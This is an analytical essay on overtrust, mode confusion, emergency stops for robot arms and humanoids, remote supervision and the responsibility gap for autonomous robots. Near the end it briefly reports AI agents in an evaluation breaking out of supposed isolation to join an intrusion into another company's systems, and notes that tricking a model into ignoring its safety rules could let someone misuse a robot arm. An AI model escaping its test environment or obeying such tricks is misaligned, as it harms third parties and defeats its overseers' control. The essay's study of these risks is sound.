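People sometimes rely on a machine for things it cannot do, which researchers call overtrust. Paul Robinette and colleagues tested this in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016). Volunteers followed a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot", controlled by a hidden researcher, to a meeting room, where they filled in a survey. The robot led some of them into the wrong room first and drove round in circles, according to Schneier on Security's *People Trust Robots, Even When They Don't Inspire Trust* (2016). The researchers then set off a fire alarm and released artificial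 smoke. All 26 participants in the main experiment followed the robot, although half had seen it perform badly a few minutes earlier.

CBS News reported that the researchers thought people saw the robot as an authority figure. In the team's earlier virtual experiments, where nobody could be hurt, people had not followed a faulty robot. Wagner (2021), in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, therefore argues that researchers need realistic emergencies, because people behave differently when they are frightened and confused. But people in a staged fire may also follow the robot because they trust the university not to let it lead them into danger.

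A later experiment produced a similar result with more people. In *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior During a Robot-Guided Evacuation*, Nayyar, Paik and colleagues (2023) set off a smoke alarm without warning while a robot offered to lead people to a distant, less familiar exit. About 95% of the 112 participants, tested under various conditions, followed the robot. This confirms that people readily follow guide robots, although following one to a working exit is not overtrust.

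Making robots explain themselves may not stop people from relying on them too much. *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues, 2020) found that explanations made people in a simulated evacuation more likely to follow a robot when the crowd was going another way. In *Who Should I Believe?* (2025), a home healthcare robot contradicted what people remembered. Many were still likely to follow its recommendation when they suspected a malfunction, whether or not it communicated transparently.

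The evacuation experiments lasted minutes, whereas *The Development of Overtrust* (Ullrich, Butz and Diefenbach, 2021) simulated four weeks. Its 110 participants imagined going on safari while a robot fed their cat. Each day, they chose between a safari trip and a dull drive to a village, where they could check on the robot and call relatives if it had failed. The robot worked perfectly until the fourth week, when it failed on three consecutive days, and the cat died unless the participant checked in time.

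Over the first three weeks, average trust rose from 5.0 to 7.8 out of 10 and checks fell from 3.2 to 2.3 a week. Under the rules, participants could still save the cat after two missed feedings, so checking every other day, or 3.5 times a week, would have been enough. On average they started just below that rate and fell further below it, and 64 of the 110 cats died. Before they left, some participants had seen a video of the robot failing. The video lowered their trust considerably at first, but most of the difference disappeared after a week in which the robot succeeded, and the video had no statistically significant effect on how many cats died.

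Real owners might check more often than people imagining a cat, though participants who had pets did not do significantly better. The result complicates the knowledge condition. A firm that shows its workers a video of the robot arm failing can say it informed them of the danger, but a few weeks of smooth operation may outweigh the warning.

### Confusion about modes

Mode confusion happens when someone believes a machine is in one mode but it is in another. The Volvos had three modes: the driver could do everything, let the car control only its speed, or let it control both speed and steering. The early software often stopped steering in tunnels, on curves and at exits without lane lines. Icons on the instrument panel showed which mode was active, but a driver looking elsewhere could miss the change.

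In a hypothetical example, a car is travelling at a speed v of 30 metres per second (108 km/h) round a bend with a radius r of 1,000 metres when the automated steering stops. If the wheels straighten, the car drifts sideways by about v²t²/2r, or 0.45t² metres, after t seconds. With 0.9 metres between the car and the edge of the lane, it crosses the line after about 1.4 seconds. A driver who thinks the car is still steering has no reason to take over, though he may have his hands on the wheel and the skill to steer.

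Updates can make a driver's correct understanding of the modes outdated. After the first Volvo update, the car kept steering in more of the places where it had previously stopped steering. Volvo told Reagan and colleagues that the updates also let drivers turn the wheel further before automated steering became inactive. A driver who had learned to switch it off with a firm tug might now give the same tug and leave it on. The dealer's paperwork contained little information about what had changed, and one of the researchers noticed the new steering behaviour on a test drive. No driver in the study used the car both before and after an update, so the results do not show whether old habits caused confusion.

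Researchers are also studying displays that could help drivers with silent failures, in which the automation fails without warning. *From Awareness to Intent* (2026) recruited 48 drivers with an average age of 27.5. All of them owned a car with automated driving features or said they were familiar with such features, so older drivers and first-time users may need more help than this group did.

People can be unsure whether a robot arm is safe to approach, because an arm that is waiting for a part can look exactly like one that is switched off. Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026) warn in *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* that ambiguous modes can encourage people to enter the robot's workspace or put their hands in the wrong place. A worker who reaches in to clear a jam has control, since he could have kept his hand out. Whether he is to blame depends on whether he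 knew, or could easily have found out, that the arm was only waiting.

### Repair work

When a robot fails at a task, the burden of repair often falls on the human, according to *Helping or watching it happen* (2026). The study used videos of 17 people playing noughts and crosses against a humanoid called Epi, which marked its squares by placing balls on a grid. Epi sometimes stopped partway, failed to grasp a ball or dropped one. Participants helped it physically, tried to work out what it was trying to do, and watched for further trouble.

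Two researchers also helped Epi, one by choosing its movements from a set of recordings and the other by supplying the balls and repositioning any that it failed to pick up. The participants learned only afterwards that someone had been controlling it. The study is exploratory and analyses selected episodes in detail, so it shows what forms help can take but not how common they are. A dropped ball is also much safer to deal with than a heavy panel.

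Workers can end up routinely correcting a robot's mistakes without anyone having assigned them the job. If a robot arm's gripper slips on one panel in 50 and the worker catches nine out of ten of those, the factory's records will show one dropped panel in 500. The manager sees a reliable machine, may raise the pace, and never learns that the worker has been lunging for panels. Bainbridge describes the same effect in automatic controllers, which can hide a fault by compensating for it until it is beyond control. Here, the worker's skill at catching panels hides the fault from the people who could have the gripper fixed.

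The work may depend on workers improvising, for example by catching falling panels. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that variation in how people perform is an "indispensable asset", without which few common safety solutions would work. Instead of forbidding these improvised repairs, the manager would do better to make them easy to report and give workers time to do so. If a worker is then hurt catching a panel, the investigator can tell from the reports whether he was taking an unusual risk or doing what had kept the line running for months.

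### Bystanders

Bystanders also adapt, though they have no training, instructions or role, and they cannot easily opt out. Araiza-Illan, Baum and colleagues point out in *A Roadmap for Responsible Robotics* that ending an interaction with a robot is harder than uninstalling an app, because a robot still affects the space around it when it is off. People who share a pavement with a delivery robot may include unaccompanied children, people with pushchairs and people with limited mobility.

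Suppose a delivery robot can stop within half a metre. Commuters learn that it always stops and begin walking out a metre in front of it. A second company then introduces a heavier robot that looks similar but needs a metre and a half to stop. The habit, safe for months, now leads to a collision, even though each company tested its own robot properly and no commuter did anything new.

Little direct evidence shows how bystanders' habits develop over months. The people in the staged evacuations are a rough guide, since they had no part in running the robot and had only just encountered it, yet they followed its guidance. Pagliarani and colleagues argue that a robot's design should support appropriate reliance by bystanders as well as users.

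A commuter may know the first robot well, but she has no duty to keep up with new models and software versions. She must still take ordinary care, and someone who jumps in front of the robot for fun can't blame its manufacturer for his injuries. But the companies chose to put robots on her route, and they can find out how people there have learned to behave. A deployer should therefore check those habits before it introduces or changes a robot, because it can't assume bystanders have read a notice.

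### When a predictable habit becomes the designer's responsibility

Workers and drivers, unlike bystanders, have accepted a role, so they could bear more of the responsibility for their habits. But organisations often know more about the consequences. Suppose the arm pushes a panel off course once in 1,000 carries. A worker who does 200 carries a month has an 82% chance of seeing no such fault that month, so he comes to believe that looking away is harmless. A company with 50 of these arms can expect about 10 faults a month. If it keeps records, it can foresee an injury that the worker has little reason to expect.

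One view is that foreseeable misuse is a design fault. Araiza-Illan and colleagues think companies must assess how people might misuse a robot and build in safeguards. Similarly, David Harkey, the president of IIHS, argues that if drivers using partial automation learn that paying attention means nudging the wheel, they will nudge the wheel. On this view, a manufacturer that knows how drivers will adapt has to design for that behaviour, just as it designs for the car's real stopping distance. Telling people not to adapt is not enough, since Volvo states in several places in its manual that the driver is ultimately responsible, and the drivers in the study were still more distracted with Pilot Assist than without it.

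The opposing view is that adults remain answerable for habits they could correct. In the Autopilot study, one driver had 12 of the 16 lockouts, three others had the remaining four, and ten had none. They all used the same model of car, so its design cannot explain the difference. Drivers also responded to reminders within about three seconds on average, so they were able to notice and act. Someone who answers a reminder and goes straight back to a phone is making a choice, and calling that a design fault would excuse reckless drivers as well as tired ones.

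But answering an alert is much easier than staying alert without one. A driver can put down a phone, but if Bainbridge is right about the half-hour limit, no one can keep watching an uneventful screen all afternoon, however hard they try. The second view is therefore convincing for the phone but not for the screen, because an employer that assigns an impossible task can't reasonably say the worker should have tried harder.

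A survey of experts gives some support to both views. The Business Times' *Misuse of driver-assistance systems biggest risk to road safety* (2026) reports the survey, which covered more than 1,000 transport specialists and which the brake manufacturer Brembo funded. Thirty per cent named misunderstanding or misuse of driver assistance as the leading cause of safety problems. Two thirds thought that advertising overstated what the systems could do. A company that encourages such a misunderstanding shares responsibility for the consequences.

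Even when any individual could correct a habit, a predictable share of people may not. The company can then be at fault for leaving out a reasonable safeguard, and the individual can also be at fault for carrying on after noticing the habit. The company's share of the fault can grow over time, because a deployer that had no reason to expect a habit when it installed the robot may have plenty of reason after six months of near-miss reports.

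### Responsibility as a capacity to respond

In these arguments, responsibility still depends on whether the operator had enough control. Longo's November 2026 report, *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, proposes a different basis for responsibility in human-swarm teams, in which people supervise groups of drones during disasters. Longo argues that equating responsibility with control unrealistically assumes that someone in these teams can always step in knowingly and deliberately.

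Longo draws on the philosopher Maureen Sie, who compares moral agency to taking part in traffic. We hold drivers responsible for their driving even though they do not deliberate about every movement of the wheel. For Longo, operators need to be generally able to recognise relevant reasons, respond to them within their role, and answer for their conduct through praise, criticism and review over time. He calls the capacity to stay attentive and respond to a situation "response-ability", and argues that organisations must sustain it.

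Displays should show operators the evidence against the system's conclusions and what role they currently have. Records should include the reasons available to the operator at the time as well as the outcome. Reviews should distinguish between people who were overloaded or lacked the skill, people who culpably broke a norm, and people who reasonably disagreed with the norm. A worker who missed the swing because he had been watching panels for four hours needs a different response from one who was reading his phone or one who thought watching the walkway mattered more.

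This proposal fits Bainbridge's 1983 advice to let operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or to have them practise on a simulator if that was impractical. Newer systems can instead adjust how much the machine does according to the operator's brain activity, heart rate or eye movements. Longo warns that operators may not understand why the level of automation changes, which would be another source of mode confusion. They may also lose skill if the machine takes over the difficult cases. Employers could reuse the measurements for discipline, and workers who expect that have good reason to hide the lapses that a review is supposed to cover.

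Longo bases the proposal on a literature review and does not test whether teams that work this way have fewer accidents or blame people more fairly. The proposal also cannot replace control when harm develops within a second, because even a well-trained operator would be too slow. Bainbridge says very fast failures need a reliable automatic response. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she says they should not build the process.

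Under Longo's approach, an investigator of a slower failure would look at the month before the panel swung. If nobody had reviewed the worker's carries, told him how rarely he was looking at the corner or let him practise stopping the arm, his employer had left him in charge without making sure he could still act. If the employer had done all of that and he had ignored it, he would deserve more of the blame, even though he could not have stopped the panel in the last second in either case.

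## Whether robots are harder to oversee than software

When the arm in the panel case runs at half speed, the worker can stop it with 0.65 seconds to spare, so his oversight works. It would fail if a new wireless stop button responded 0.7 seconds later than the old one, or if he stood a step too far from the button. It would also fail if the panel were so heavy that he had to set it down before letting go, or if he glanced at the far corner less often.

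Oversight is fragile when it works in normal conditions but fails after a small change in delay, position, load or attention. At full speed the worker had no effective oversight, because he could never have stopped the arm in time, and an inspector who timed him would have found this out. At half speed his oversight was fragile, but the same inspector would see him stop the arm and would pass the system. After an accident, the factory could point to a working button, a trained worker and a passed inspection, which would make the worker look like the only part of the system that failed.

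Küçükuncular claims only that a robot's physical mechanisms can make oversight fragile. This does not show that robots are harder to oversee than software, because oversight of software can be fragile too. For example, a bank clerk who checks a program's loan refusals may read each one closely at 20 a day but approve them unread at 200.

### Five comparisons

When a bank's loan-scoring program or a factory's robot arm starts making errors, the people overseeing it will want to pause it, undo the damage, review further actions before they take effect, replay what went wrong, and test a repair in isolation.

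Pausing the factory's arm is harder than pausing the bank's program. The bank can suspend its program for a week and find every application where it was. When the factory halts the arm, the panel keeps its momentum, the worker may still be pulling on his end, and somebody has to hold the load afterwards.

A robot's mistakes can be harder to undo than software's. The bank can reverse a wrong refusal, even if the applicant has lost the house by then, but nobody can reverse a broken wrist. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) similarly contrasts a blocked message in a software system, which leaves no physical trace, with a collision or a dropped object, which is irreversible.

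A clerk can check each refusal letter before it goes out, but no one can approve each force a robot arm applies, because the controller recalculates the forces every few milliseconds. A supervisor has to approve the arm's path and speed in advance instead. But *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of the field, points out that the same command can have different physical consequences in different circumstances. For example, a trolley may be blocking a path that was clear when the supervisor approved it.

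Qin and colleagues tested both kinds of check in 1,000 simulated trials. Their supervisory software intercepted 96.2% of unauthorised actions before they began, and other methods of filtering actions in advance did about as well. But advance checks could not detect problems that arose later. When conditions drifted during an action, a system without continuous monitoring always carried on unsafely, while one with monitoring did so 22.2% of the time.

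The bank's engineers can replay a decision by running the same application through the same version of the program, and they can change one figure to see whether the decision changes. The factory would need the worker's exact grip and timing to replay the swing, but nobody recorded them, so any simulation would rely on guesses about them. Some software is also hard to replay, such as an AI agent that acted on web pages that have since changed.

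**Testing in isolation.** The bank can try a new version of its software on last year's applications without affecting any applicant. Testing the factory's arm without the worker leaves out half of the coupled system, and two controllers that are stable alone can be unstable together. Simulation helps, but *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes a persistent "reality gap" in which models trained in simulation often don't behave as intended in the physical world. Physical tests avoid that gap but cover only the situations and hours that testers can arrange.

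The bank's software is easier to oversee in all five comparisons, partly because a loan decision can wait. The results would be different for software that acts in milliseconds. Robots differ most from software in how safely they can be paused, because a stop command can itself cause harm.

### What a stop command does

A safe state is a condition that a robot can be put into and left in without causing harm. For most machines, it is "off". *Stop Categories*, by the robot arm manufacturer Universal Robots, lists the three kinds of stop defined in IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines. The uses in the table are those Universal Robots gives for its own arms.

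| Category | What happens | Use on a robot arm | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power goes off immediately | Faults and breaches of a safety limit | Joints coast, and a powered gripper may let go |
| 1 | The arm stops under control, then power goes off | Emergency stop button | The arm keeps moving while it slows down |
| 2 | The arm stops under control and power stays on | Protective stop, for example when someone enters a guarded area | A later fault could move the arm, since its motors still have power |

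Cutting the power does not by itself stop even an ordinary robot arm. Doosan Robotics' *Safety-rated Stop Subfunction* explains that the joints keep turning through inertia, so the brakes have to engage at the same moment.

The brakes hold the arm but not necessarily what it is carrying. If the gripper holds the panel by suction from an electric pump, a Category 0 stop can drop the panel on the worker's feet. A designer can prevent this with a valve that traps the vacuum, or with jaws that a spring keeps closed. Brakes can also do harm if the arm has pinned someone's hand against the bench, because locking the joints keeps the hand there. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* concludes that no response is safe for every robot, because an immediate stop can be dangerous when a robot is balancing, bearing a load or touching something.

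### Why a humanoid cannot simply switch off

A standing or walking humanoid constantly makes small corrections to stay upright, and falls if it loses power. Agility Robotics' Digit 5, a warehouse humanoid, is 1.8 metres tall and weighs 128.8 kilograms, according to InfoCity's *Представлен Digit 5* (2026). If it toppled like a rigid pole hinged at the feet, its head would hit the floor at √(3gL), or about 7 metres per second, where g is the acceleration due to gravity and L is the robot's height. From a lean of 5 degrees, the fall would take about 1.3 seconds. These figures are rough because real legs bend, but a person standing next to the robot would have little time to move away.

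Conventional safety engineering assumes that a machine without power is harmless, but a humanoid's safe state is a balanced standstill, which requires power, sensors and working software. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) calls this mismatch the "fail-passive gap".

Ding and colleagues at Siemens built a small work cell to find out where the conventional methods stop working. A Unitree G1, a humanoid robot often used in research, moved small cubes around an area of 3 by 1.5 metres. A row of light beams, called a light curtain, ran along the open side. When someone broke a beam, a safety controller sent the robot a wireless command to stand still.

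| Stage | Time |
|---|---|
| Light curtain detects the person | 11 ms |
| Safety controller reads the signal | 4–10 ms |
| Safety controller runs its program | 15–40 ms |
| Wireless message reaches the robot | 30–39 ms, with a cut-off at 192 ms |
| Robot's computer processes the command | 5–20 ms |
| Robot reaches a balanced standstill | 300–1,000 ms |

Engineers can calculate how often the equipment in the first four stages will fail. They can also do this for the last stage in a Siemens reference design for an ordinary machine, where two switches cut the power. The estimated rate for those switches is one dangerous failure in about 690 million hours. The humanoid uses balance software instead of the switches, and nobody has established how often that software fails.

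Ding and colleagues put the worst-case total at about 1.1 seconds, assuming the normal wireless delay. If a message took the full 192 milliseconds, the total would be nearly 1.3 seconds. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers about 1.8 metres in the first case and 2 metres in the second, both more than the shorter side of the cell. A light curtain placed for the normal delay would therefore be about 25 centimetres too close when the network was slow, so oversight that relies on it is fragile.

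How quickly the robot can stop also depends on its posture. If the stop command arrives while one foot is in the air, the robot generally has to finish the step before it can stand still. Braking harder does not help, because too abrupt a halt can knock the robot over.

Long, Abbeel and colleagues (2026) show in *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* that whether a humanoid robot can stop safely depends on when it receives the command. They trained a controller to bring a G1 humanoid to a standing stop, then tested it in simulation from 179,650 starting points taken from recorded human movements. It succeeded in 96.4% of them. The success rate stayed above 94% at speeds below 2 metres per second, and the robot reached the limit of what it could recover from at around 2 to 3 metres per second.

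The researchers also tried the stop on a real G1, 30 times in each of five motions. It failed between one and three times in each of the three easiest motions and 28 times in the hardest. These counts are less certain than the simulated ones because the researchers had not recorded the robot's pose. They inferred the falls from the readings of the same software that predicts whether a stop will succeed.

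That software also switches the motors to damping if the predicted chance of a successful stop is too low. In damping, the motors resist movement but do not hold the robot up. In one simulated test set, 797 of 16,161 stops would have failed if the robot had always tried to stay standing. The strictest setting allowed only 31 of those 797, but it also rejected 1,491 stops that would have worked. If every rejected stop ends in a fall, the total number of falls rises from 797 to 2,288. The strictest setting therefore reduces harm only if a failed attempt to stand causes, on average, at least about three times as much harm as a damped fall. That depends on who is nearby and what the robot is carrying, which nobody knows when an engineer chooses the setting.

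Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, propose continuously monitoring whether a robot can stop safely, not just when somebody presses the stop button. They define a "safe-stoppable envelope" as the set of states from which a stop succeeds with at least a chosen probability. Their monitor estimates whether the robot is still inside the envelope and can trigger a stop before the robot leaves it.

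The difficulty of stopping a running humanoid safely affects who is responsible when it falls. Suppose a supervisor sees a person approaching the robot and presses the stop button, and the robot falls on the person because it was in mid-stride. The supervisor did what any training course would teach. Long and colleagues note that in some states an immediate stop may fail even though the robot could have stopped safely a moment later, but no supervisor can be expected to time the press to the robot's gait. The deployer or integrator had already made the more important decision, which was to let the robot run near people at a speed from which it could not reliably stop.

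### The unfinished standard and Digit 5

Safety standards for robots do not yet cover this problem. According to BSI, the British standards body, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes self-balancing robots, the one for industrial robots does not address the risks of robots moving around, and the one for service robots does not address industrial sites.

The International Organization for Standardization is writing a standard, ISO 25785-1, to fill these gaps. The draft on ISO's website covers industrial robots, with legs or wheels, that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. It applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, and it leaves out exoskeletons and robots whose speed and direction a person controls entirely. A second part will deal with fitting such robots into particular workplaces, where many of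 the integrator's decisions arise.

The project won approval in May 2025 and involves more than 120 experts from 17 countries, who aim to publish around May 2028, according to ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다*. In September 2026 the draft was still in committee and 89 member countries had yet to vote on it, according to TecnoAndroid's *Digit 5 di Agility Robotics si accovaccia per evitare gli urti*. Manufacturers are already building humanoids, and China alone produced more than 40,000 in the first half of 2026, according to Global Times' *China's MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard* (2026).

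Until the standard is published, integrators and investigators have no agreed test or norm for how a humanoid should stop. But manufacturers know their robots can fall, so the lack of a standard does not excuse them from planning for falls.

Agility's designs show one way to plan for the risk that a robot falls when it loses power. heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* describes an earlier version with a Category 1 emergency stop, which kept the motors powered until the robot had come to rest without falling. Digit 5, which Agility unveiled in September 2026, has a wider range of responses. When its sensors detect a person, it can stand still, step back or, if the person comes very close, squat into a sitting position. Agility's technology chief told TecnoAndroid that the company wanted to move away from a robot that simply shuts off and restarts.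 Squatting brings the robot closer to a true safe state because it has less far to fall if it then loses power.

It is not yet known how well this works around workers. Agility's robots have logged more than 65,000 hours, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026), but earlier models had to work behind barriers, so those hours provide little evidence about sharing an aisle with people. Claims Journal also reports that legged humanoids remain less predictable and riskier near people than similar wheeled robots. NVIDIA, which supplies the safety computer, says third-party certification is still to come, and Agility plans to give customers early access in the first half of 2027.

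Digit 5 also changes oversight. A nearby worker no longer has to reach a button in time, but somebody has to make sure the sensors detect a person crouching behind a pallet.

### When a remote supervisor loses the connection

A remote supervisor watches a robot through its cameras and sends commands over a network, so any delay in the connection leaves less time to intervene. Suppose a delivery robot travels at 1.5 metres per second, its video reaches the supervisor 0.3 seconds late and commands take 0.2 seconds to reach the robot. The robot moves 75 centimetres during those delays, and farther while the supervisor reacts.

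If the connection fails, the supervisor can neither see the robot nor stop it. Engineers prepare for this with a watchdog, a timer on the robot that restarts each time a valid message arrives. If the timer runs out, the robot carries out a response someone chose in advance. A 0.2-second timer may stop the delivery robot at every brief interruption, which annoys customers and blocks the pavement, while a 3-second timer lets it travel 4.5 metres with nobody in control.

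Ding and colleagues tested the watchdog in their cell by breaking the connection in four ways, three times each, including disconnecting an antenna and switching off the wireless access point. The robot reached a balanced standstill every time, within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds. This is encouraging, but 12 successes in a row are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about one in five. The robot also stayed within range of a single access point, whereas one that roams through a warehouse must switch between several, which adds delay.

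If a robot loses contact, stopping is sensible inside a work cell, but not on a level crossing or in the fast lane of a motorway. Before the robot sets out, someone has to decide what it should do in each place where it might lose contact.

As with other short windows, the people who chose the timer and the response are mainly responsible for what happens during the outage. A supervisor who sends the robot into an area known to have a poor signal could share the blame.

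Software agents can also end up unsupervised. An agent running on a distant server will wait if it needs approval for each purchase, but otherwise it may keep spending money for hours. A delivery robot that stops on the pavement is at least visible, and a passer-by can call the number on its side.

### Why software can be harder to oversee

A stranded robot is easy to notice, and there are other reasons to think robots may be easier to oversee than software. Some software leaves people less time to act than a robot does. If a faulty trading program places 1,000 orders a second and its supervisor takes 3 seconds to press the stop button, 3,000 orders go out first, which may bankrupt the firm even though the button works. A robot arm has to accelerate a physical mass, which limits how much it can do in 3 seconds.

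Software errors can also spread quickly, since a bank can sell its scoring program to 50 others in a day and the same error then affects applicants across the country. When a robot hits someone with a panel, everybody in the workshop can see it, but applicants can't see the error in a scoring program because each receives an ordinary refusal letter. It may take years of statistics to show that the program treats one neighbourhood unfairly.

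Harm done by software is not always easier to undo than harm done by a robot. Nobody can make stolen medical records secret again, and a company that loses its only backup cannot get it back. Testing software in isolation can also fail. The evaluation group METR reported in August 2026 that hundreds of OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents had taken part in breaking into another company's systems during an evaluation in July.

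Unlike software, robots have physical limits that engineers can use. An arm bolted to the floor cannot injure anyone beyond its reach. An integrator can put a fence around it or fit motors too weak to break a bone, and these protections work whatever commands the software sends. Robot makers can also draw on decades of safety engineering. Perlo and colleagues point out that researchers have long studied robot safety, and that many of the risks of embodied AI extend those of AI without a body.

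These arguments are strong, but they compare very different systems. A fenced welding arm is easier to oversee than a network of autonomous agents, and a slow loan-processing program is easier to oversee than a running humanoid. A comparison meant to show what a body adds should keep the software the same. A factory might use one AI model both to write its e-mails and to plan its robot arm's movements. Anyone who can trick the model into ignoring its safety rules can then misuse the arm too, a weakness that Perlo and colleagues report in commercially available robots. The arm adds momentum, contact and irreversible injury to the model's existing difficulties, but it also has limits on reach and force that the e-mail program lacks.

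A body makes oversight harder when those limits cannot be set low enough to prevent serious harm while letting the robot do its job. A small arm that sorts pills can be too weak to hurt anyone, but Digit 5 cannot be, because it has to lift loads of about 23 kilograms and carry its own weight.

### Fleets that share software

Being local is less of an advantage for robots when thousands of them run the same program. Suppose a fault makes a robot misjudge a doorway once in 100,000 hours. A shop that runs one robot for 20 hours a day would wait almost 14 years, on average, to see the error. A fleet of 10,000 robots on the same schedule would produce about two such errors a day.

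That is worse for the people in the doorways, but it makes the fleet easier to oversee, because the operator can recognise the pattern within days and correct every machine. Once the operator has seen the pattern, it can also be to blame for later cases.

On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless taxis from freeways after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get round highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt. Fortune reported that month in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* that the company then paused driverless freeway rides across the United States, for the second time that year, while its cars continued to give more than half a million rides a week on city streets. Waymo could withdraw its cars from the roads where the problem had occurred before solving it, whereas no authority could rid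 every human driver of a bad habit in a day.

A shared update can correct a whole fleet only once engineers know what to change, and that can take time. Carscoops reported in November 2026, in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, that one of the two recalls had no fix yet. A bad update would also reach every car as easily as a good one.

Being hard to oversee is also different from being dangerous. In more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, Waymo found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, even though no one sits behind the wheel to correct them. But Perlo and colleagues cite several reports of more injuries at industrial sites after AI-controlled robots arrived. A robot that rarely makes mistakes may be safe without much oversight, but somebody still has to be able to respond when it does make one.

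### When the claim holds

Robots are therefore harder to oversee than software only under certain conditions. The four that make the most difference are a short intervention window, no simple safe state, contact with people, and poor observability, meaning that the overseer cannot see or measure what matters in time. The table applies these conditions to typical versions of the systems discussed here.

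| System | Short window | No simple safe state | Contact with people | Poor observability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fenced factory arm | Rarely matters, since people are outside | No, brakes hold it | No | No |
| Arm carrying a panel with a worker | Yes | Partly, because of the load | Yes | Yes, the worker's grip and intention are unknown |
| Humanoid walking among workers | Yes | Yes | Possible at any time | Yes, a supervisor cannot see whether it could stop |
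| Driverless taxi on a freeway | Yes | Partly, since stopping in a lane is dangerous | Only in a crash | Less so, if the car keeps detailed records |
| Loan-scoring program | No | No, the bank can suspend it | No | Partly, since unfairness shows only in statistics |
| Fast trading program or AI agents | Yes | Usually no, though halting can be costly | No | Often |

Short windows and poor observability also occur in software, as the last row shows. Contact with people and the lack of a simple safe state usually arise only in systems with a body, and each worsens one of the other problems. Contact makes the system harder to observe because part of what is happening is hidden in the person's muscles. The lack of a simple safe state leaves less time to intervene because the robot needs some of the window to reach safety.

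These conditions matter more when they occur together. A fast arm with reliable brakes can stop as soon as a sensor detects someone, and a humanoid that moves slowly behind a fence can fall without hurting anyone. When a fast humanoid works beside people, the supervisor has about a second to act and cannot tell whether pressing the stop button will help.

Most of these conditions result from decisions about how to use the robot. If a warehouse manager takes down the fence around a humanoid to save space, the robot and its software stay the same, but oversight that was adequate before may now be fragile. The manager has a duty to find out whether the people in the aisle can still rely on that oversight.

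## Placing responsibility on the robot itself

If the humanoid in that warehouse falls on someone, an investigator may write that the robot was responsible. Küçükuncular considers it an error to attribute too much to the machine, but whether the investigator has made that error depends on what they mean by "responsible".

Calling a robot responsible for an injury can mean that the robot was a cause of it, which is usually true and harmless, as long as readers remember the other causes. It can also mean that the law should let people sue the robot. A legislature could adopt that rule for practical reasons, as legislatures did for companies, without believing anything about the robot's mind. Finally, it can mean that the robot deserves blame, which would require it to understand what it was doing and to be able to choose otherwise.

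People go wrong when they use evidence for one of these claims to support another. For example, a log of the balance software failing shows that the robot was a cause, but not that the robot deserves blame or that the manager who took down the fence is blameless.

An agent can act on goals without deserving blame. A dog that knocks over a toddler, for example, has acted but has not wronged anyone. *Instrumental Robots* (Köhler, 2020) adopts an account on which an agent needs some representation of its surroundings, a goal, and the ability to act when the representation does not match the goal. A program that plays the board game Go qualifies because it represents the board, aims to win and selects moves. Köhler calls such systems "minimal agents" and puts animals and children in the same class.

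Köhler assumes that current AI lacks whatever else blame requires. Cheng and Zhang (2025), in *The Mechanism of Responsibility Generation and the Logic of Ethical Governance*, support this view by arguing that only a conscious being can understand what its actions mean and so answer for them. They contrast this with the view of Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders that a system can count as a moral agent if it is interactive, autonomous and adaptive, whatever goes on inside it. A warehouse robot could have all three properties without being able to understand a complaint about its conduct. Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, takes a middle position, arguing that today's systems do not qualify as responsible, but that a future one that learned to act out of real concern for others could bear a small share of responsibility.

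### The responsibility-gap argument

If today's robots cannot deserve blame, a problem arises when a robot does something that surprised everyone involved. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues that learning machines will cause harms for which nobody can fairly answer. The argument has five premises and a conclusion:

1. It is fair to hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they had enough control over it, which includes knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose differently.
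2. With an ordinary machine, somebody has that control. The manufacturer specifies in a manual what the machine will do, and an operator who follows the manual takes over control, and responsibility with it.
3. A learning machine changes its own rules as it works, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict what it will do in a given situation.
4. Often nobody can supervise it either, because it has information that people lack or because it works too fast.
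5. Society will not give up such machines, because simpler ones cannot do the same jobs.
6. Some harms will therefore occur for which it would be unfair to hold anyone responsible.

One of Matthias's examples is an imagined version of AIBO, Sony's robot dog, that adjusts its own walking style. By trial and error, it settles on galloping, which saves battery power. It then runs into a small child and injures him. Sony's engineers did not program the gallop, and the parents did not ask for it. Matthias attributes such behaviour to the machine itself but does not propose to blame or punish it, and concludes that morality and the law need a new way of dealing with these cases.

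### Testing the premises

The third premise is only partly true. Sony's engineers could not have predicted that particular gait, but they could have predicted that a robot experimenting with its gait in a family home might run into a child. If the robot weighs 2 kilograms, its kinetic energy (½mv²) is 0.04 joules when it walks at 0.2 metres per second and 1 joule, or 25 times as much, when it gallops at 1 metre per second. By limiting its speed to 0.2 metres per second, the engineers would have protected the child from every fast gait, including those nobody had thought of.

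Matthias considers a similar reply about lifts that learn a building's traffic patterns. The manufacturer may know that 97% of them work almost perfectly, but Matthias thinks this statistic cannot settle who is responsible, because it does not rule out errors. That standard is too high, since a bus company can be to blame for skipping inspections even though it cannot predict which buses' brakes will fail.

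The premise also fits fewer robots than Matthias expected. As Kuehn and colleagues observed, training fixes most robots' abilities before deployment, so engineers can test the version people will meet. They may still be unable to predict everything the robot will do, because a neural network stores what it learns as connection strengths, which nobody can read like a list of rules.

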